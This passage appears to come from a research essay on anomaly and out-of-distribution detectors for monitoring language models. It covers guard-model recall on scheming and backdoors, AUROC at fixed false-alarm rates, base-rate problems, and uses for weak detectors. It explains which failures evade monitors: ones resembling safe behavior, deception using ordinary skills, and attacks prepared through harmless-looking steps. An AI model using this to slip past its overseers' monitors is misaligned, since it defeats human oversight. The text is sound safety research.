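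Detection also depends on what the new behavior resembles. Attempts to control the user lay close to the line between safe and unsafe conversations, and the Gemma guard model caught 82.7% of them without any OOD detector, presumably because they resemble failures it had learned. Training on more kinds of failure can help the guard model catch new ones. When the researchers added six of the seven new failures to its training data and tested it on the seventh, its recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% when the seventh was scheming, but only from 0.0% to 1.9% when it was insecure code. An operator ought to worry most about a failure that resembles safe behavior and no known failure, because both the guard model and the OOD detector will tend to miss it.

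Behavior can also be near in activations but far in process, which is why weight perturbation found the software-engineer backdoor much more easily. But deception that relies on a model's ordinary skills could be near in both senses. The third premise is plausible, but the examples show only that such cases exist, not that they are common.

### What richer models change

The cause in the fourth premise has two parts. A network may discard the information that distinguishes an anomaly, or it may keep that information in a few directions that the detector can't identify among thousands.

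Language models should lose less information, because training on all kinds of text rewards a model for representing almost anything people write about. The evidence from larger models is mostly encouraging. Bai and colleagues found that harmful requests became easier to detect as models grew, and larger DINOv3 models made unfamiliar images easier to detect. In the Qwen family, the average recall of Feng and colleagues' monitor with both detectors rose from 29.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 37.0% at 32 billion. The smaller model with detectors did slightly better than the larger guard model without them, which had an average recall of 28.5%.

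The improvement is slow, though. Multiplying the number of parameters by about 21 added 7 points, and at that rate another increase of the same size would still leave more than half of the failures undetected. In the Gemma family, the average fell from 39.2% for the model with 9 billion parameters to 33.3% for the one with 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained the largest model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size.

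Johnston and colleagues found that anomalies were harder to detect in Llama 3.1 than in the less capable Mistral, and they raise the possibility that training on more text makes detection harder. This is weak evidence against the optimists' view, because much of the gap comes from tasks on which Llama never learned the odd behavior.

Results on individual tasks are more informative than the average. Llama learned Bob's rule for city populations, but the highest AUROC from any detector and layer, selected after seeing the results, was only 0.581. The highest for Mistral on the same task was 0.987.

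Finding the right directions is still difficult in language models, and a model with more activations may have more irrelevant directions. Feng and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance in the activations of the original pretrained Gemma model raised average recall on the new failures only from 31.3% to 32.1%, while the same distance in the activations of the fine-tuned guard model raised it to 38.1%. They attribute the difference to the guard model's training, which concentrates information about safety in its activations at the last token. If so, the more successful detector depended partly on labeled examples of unsafe conversations for the directions it measured, even though its Gaussian was fitted only to safe data.

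Rich representations therefore address half of the fourth premise. They make it more likely that the activations contain the difference, but they don't show which part of the activations a detector should examine.

### Tests without an opponent

The natural OOD benchmarks also differ from some safety problems because nobody selected their photographs of plants, textures and house numbers to get past a detector. Detectors can weaken when something is optimized against them, so the older record may overstate how well they would work against an opponent. This strengthens the pessimistic argument for threats that involve one. It matters less for a model that generalizes badly, because nothing is trying to hide the failure.

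In his proposal for ARC, Christiano described a test in which a defender would commit to a detection method and an attacker would then choose how to build a backdoor into the model. He wrote that if defenders could reliably win, this would be meaningful evidence about whether people can distinguish the mechanisms inside a model.

### What an AUROC means at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUROC makes weak detectors look better than they would be in use, because it averages over thresholds that no operator could afford. To estimate what a detector would catch at a realistic threshold, suppose that the scores of normal and anomalous cases both follow bell curves with the same spread. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate and $z_f$ the number of standard deviations above the normal mean that a share $f$ of normal cases exceeds. Then

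$$\text{recall} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - z_f\right)$$

$\Phi$ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For an AUROC of 0.80, $\Phi^{-1}$ is 0.84, so the two means are 1.19 standard deviations apart. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the normal mean. That threshold is 1.14 standard deviations above the anomalous mean, so only 13% of anomalies score that high.

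| AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 16% |

EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for a simple detector on an earlier, easier version of the Alice and Bob tests. A detector with that AUROC would catch only half the anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the later version with more names, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral, which corresponds to catching about 15% at the same false-alarm rate. For the software-engineer backdoor, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, which corresponds to catching 2%, and weight perturbation had 0.982, which corresponds to 74%.

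Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and a mixture of easy and hard anomalies can behave quite differently. The guard model of Feng and colleagues caught 38.8% of unsafe conversations, including the familiar kinds, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The formula predicts that it would catch about 30% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and 50% at 2%, but it caught 33.7% and 44.1%. Changing the threshold made less difference than predicted, probably because the guard model recognizes some kinds of failure easily and others hardly at all.

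### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. If $\pi$ is the share of cases that are anomalous and $r$ is the recall, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a developer runs a detector over a million cases, of which 10 are anomalous. With a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector catches 9.5 anomalies on average and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Under the bell-curve assumption, this detector would have an AUROC of 0.9975, which is higher than almost any result on language models that didn't involve a planted backdoor or simple arithmetic.

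*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Axelsson considered a small office network that produces a million log records a day. He grouped these into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumed that two of the events were intrusions. If a detector caught 70% of intrusions and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the operator would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion.

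Axelsson thought the false-alarm rate had to be about 1 in 100,000. He drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting a warning device well before half its alarms are false. By the bell-curve formula, catching 70% of anomalies at that false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.9996.

He then compared this requirement with published results. The anomaly detectors he plotted, all from one study, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for signs of known attacks came close, but in the largest evaluation their detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. People who monitor language models face the same choice between trained classifiers that miss unfamiliar threats and anomaly detectors that raise too many alarms. Axelsson left open whether anyone could detect novel intrusions without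 anomaly detection.

The comparison is limited because a developer can choose which cases to monitor. An agent may take a million steps a day, but only 1,000 that could do serious harm, such as sending money or changing access permissions. If the detector scores only those, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about ten alarms a day, which one person could check. However, the detector will miss an attack prepared through steps that looked harmless.

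### Uses for a weak detector

How good a detector has to be depends on how much harm its misses and false alarms do. In filtering training data, both can do little harm. Johnston and colleagues suggest discarding anomalous training examples or investigating them. If a developer discards the 10% of normal examples that look strangest, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 also removes about 46% of the anomalous ones, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 removes about 85%. Such filtering is worthwhile if the harm is roughly proportional to the number of bad examples, but much less so if a handful is enough to teach the model the behavior. The developer also loses rare but useful data, such as the small amount of Swahili in the training set.

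A weak detector can also rank cases for people to review. Suppose reviewers have time to read 1,000 of the million cases. If they chose cases at random, they would almost certainly find none of the 10 anomalies. If they read the cases with the highest scores, they would find 0.3 on average with an AUROC of 0.80, 2.2 with 0.95 and 5.8 with 0.99. False alarms add no work because the amount of reading is fixed. One discovery may be enough if it reveals a cause the developer can fix. With an AUROC of 0.95, the chance of finding at least one of the 10 is about 92%, provided the detector's misses are independent. But if the anomalies are all of one kind, as Bob's answers were, the detector may miss all of them.

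A detector used to screen cases for a more intensive check needs high recall, because the second stage can't catch anomalies that the first one misses. To catch 95% of anomalies, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 has to pass on about 68% of normal cases, so most cases still need the second check. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 passes on about 25%, and one with 0.99 passes on 5%. In the example with a million cases, passing on 25% leaves about 250,000 for the second check. If that check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and its errors are independent of the first stage's, it raises about 250 false alarms. If it also has 95% recall, the two stages together catch about 9 of the 10 anomalies. The drop from 10,000 false alarms to 250 is large, but most of it comes from the accuracy of the second check.

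Stopping a first catastrophic act is the hardest use of a detector, because there is no earlier miss to learn from. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 1% has about an even chance of catching the act. To raise that chance to 95%, the operator would have to interrupt a quarter of all normal actions. An even chance of preventing a catastrophe is valuable if the interruptions are tolerable, but it is a poor reason to deploy a model that would be too dangerous without the detector.

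After a detector flags an act, someone still has to decide whether the alarm is real. Christiano thinks it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations and apply oversight to them, but he notes that people may have no adequate way to judge some high-stakes cases. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may work where the stakes are low, and that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better ways of testing them.
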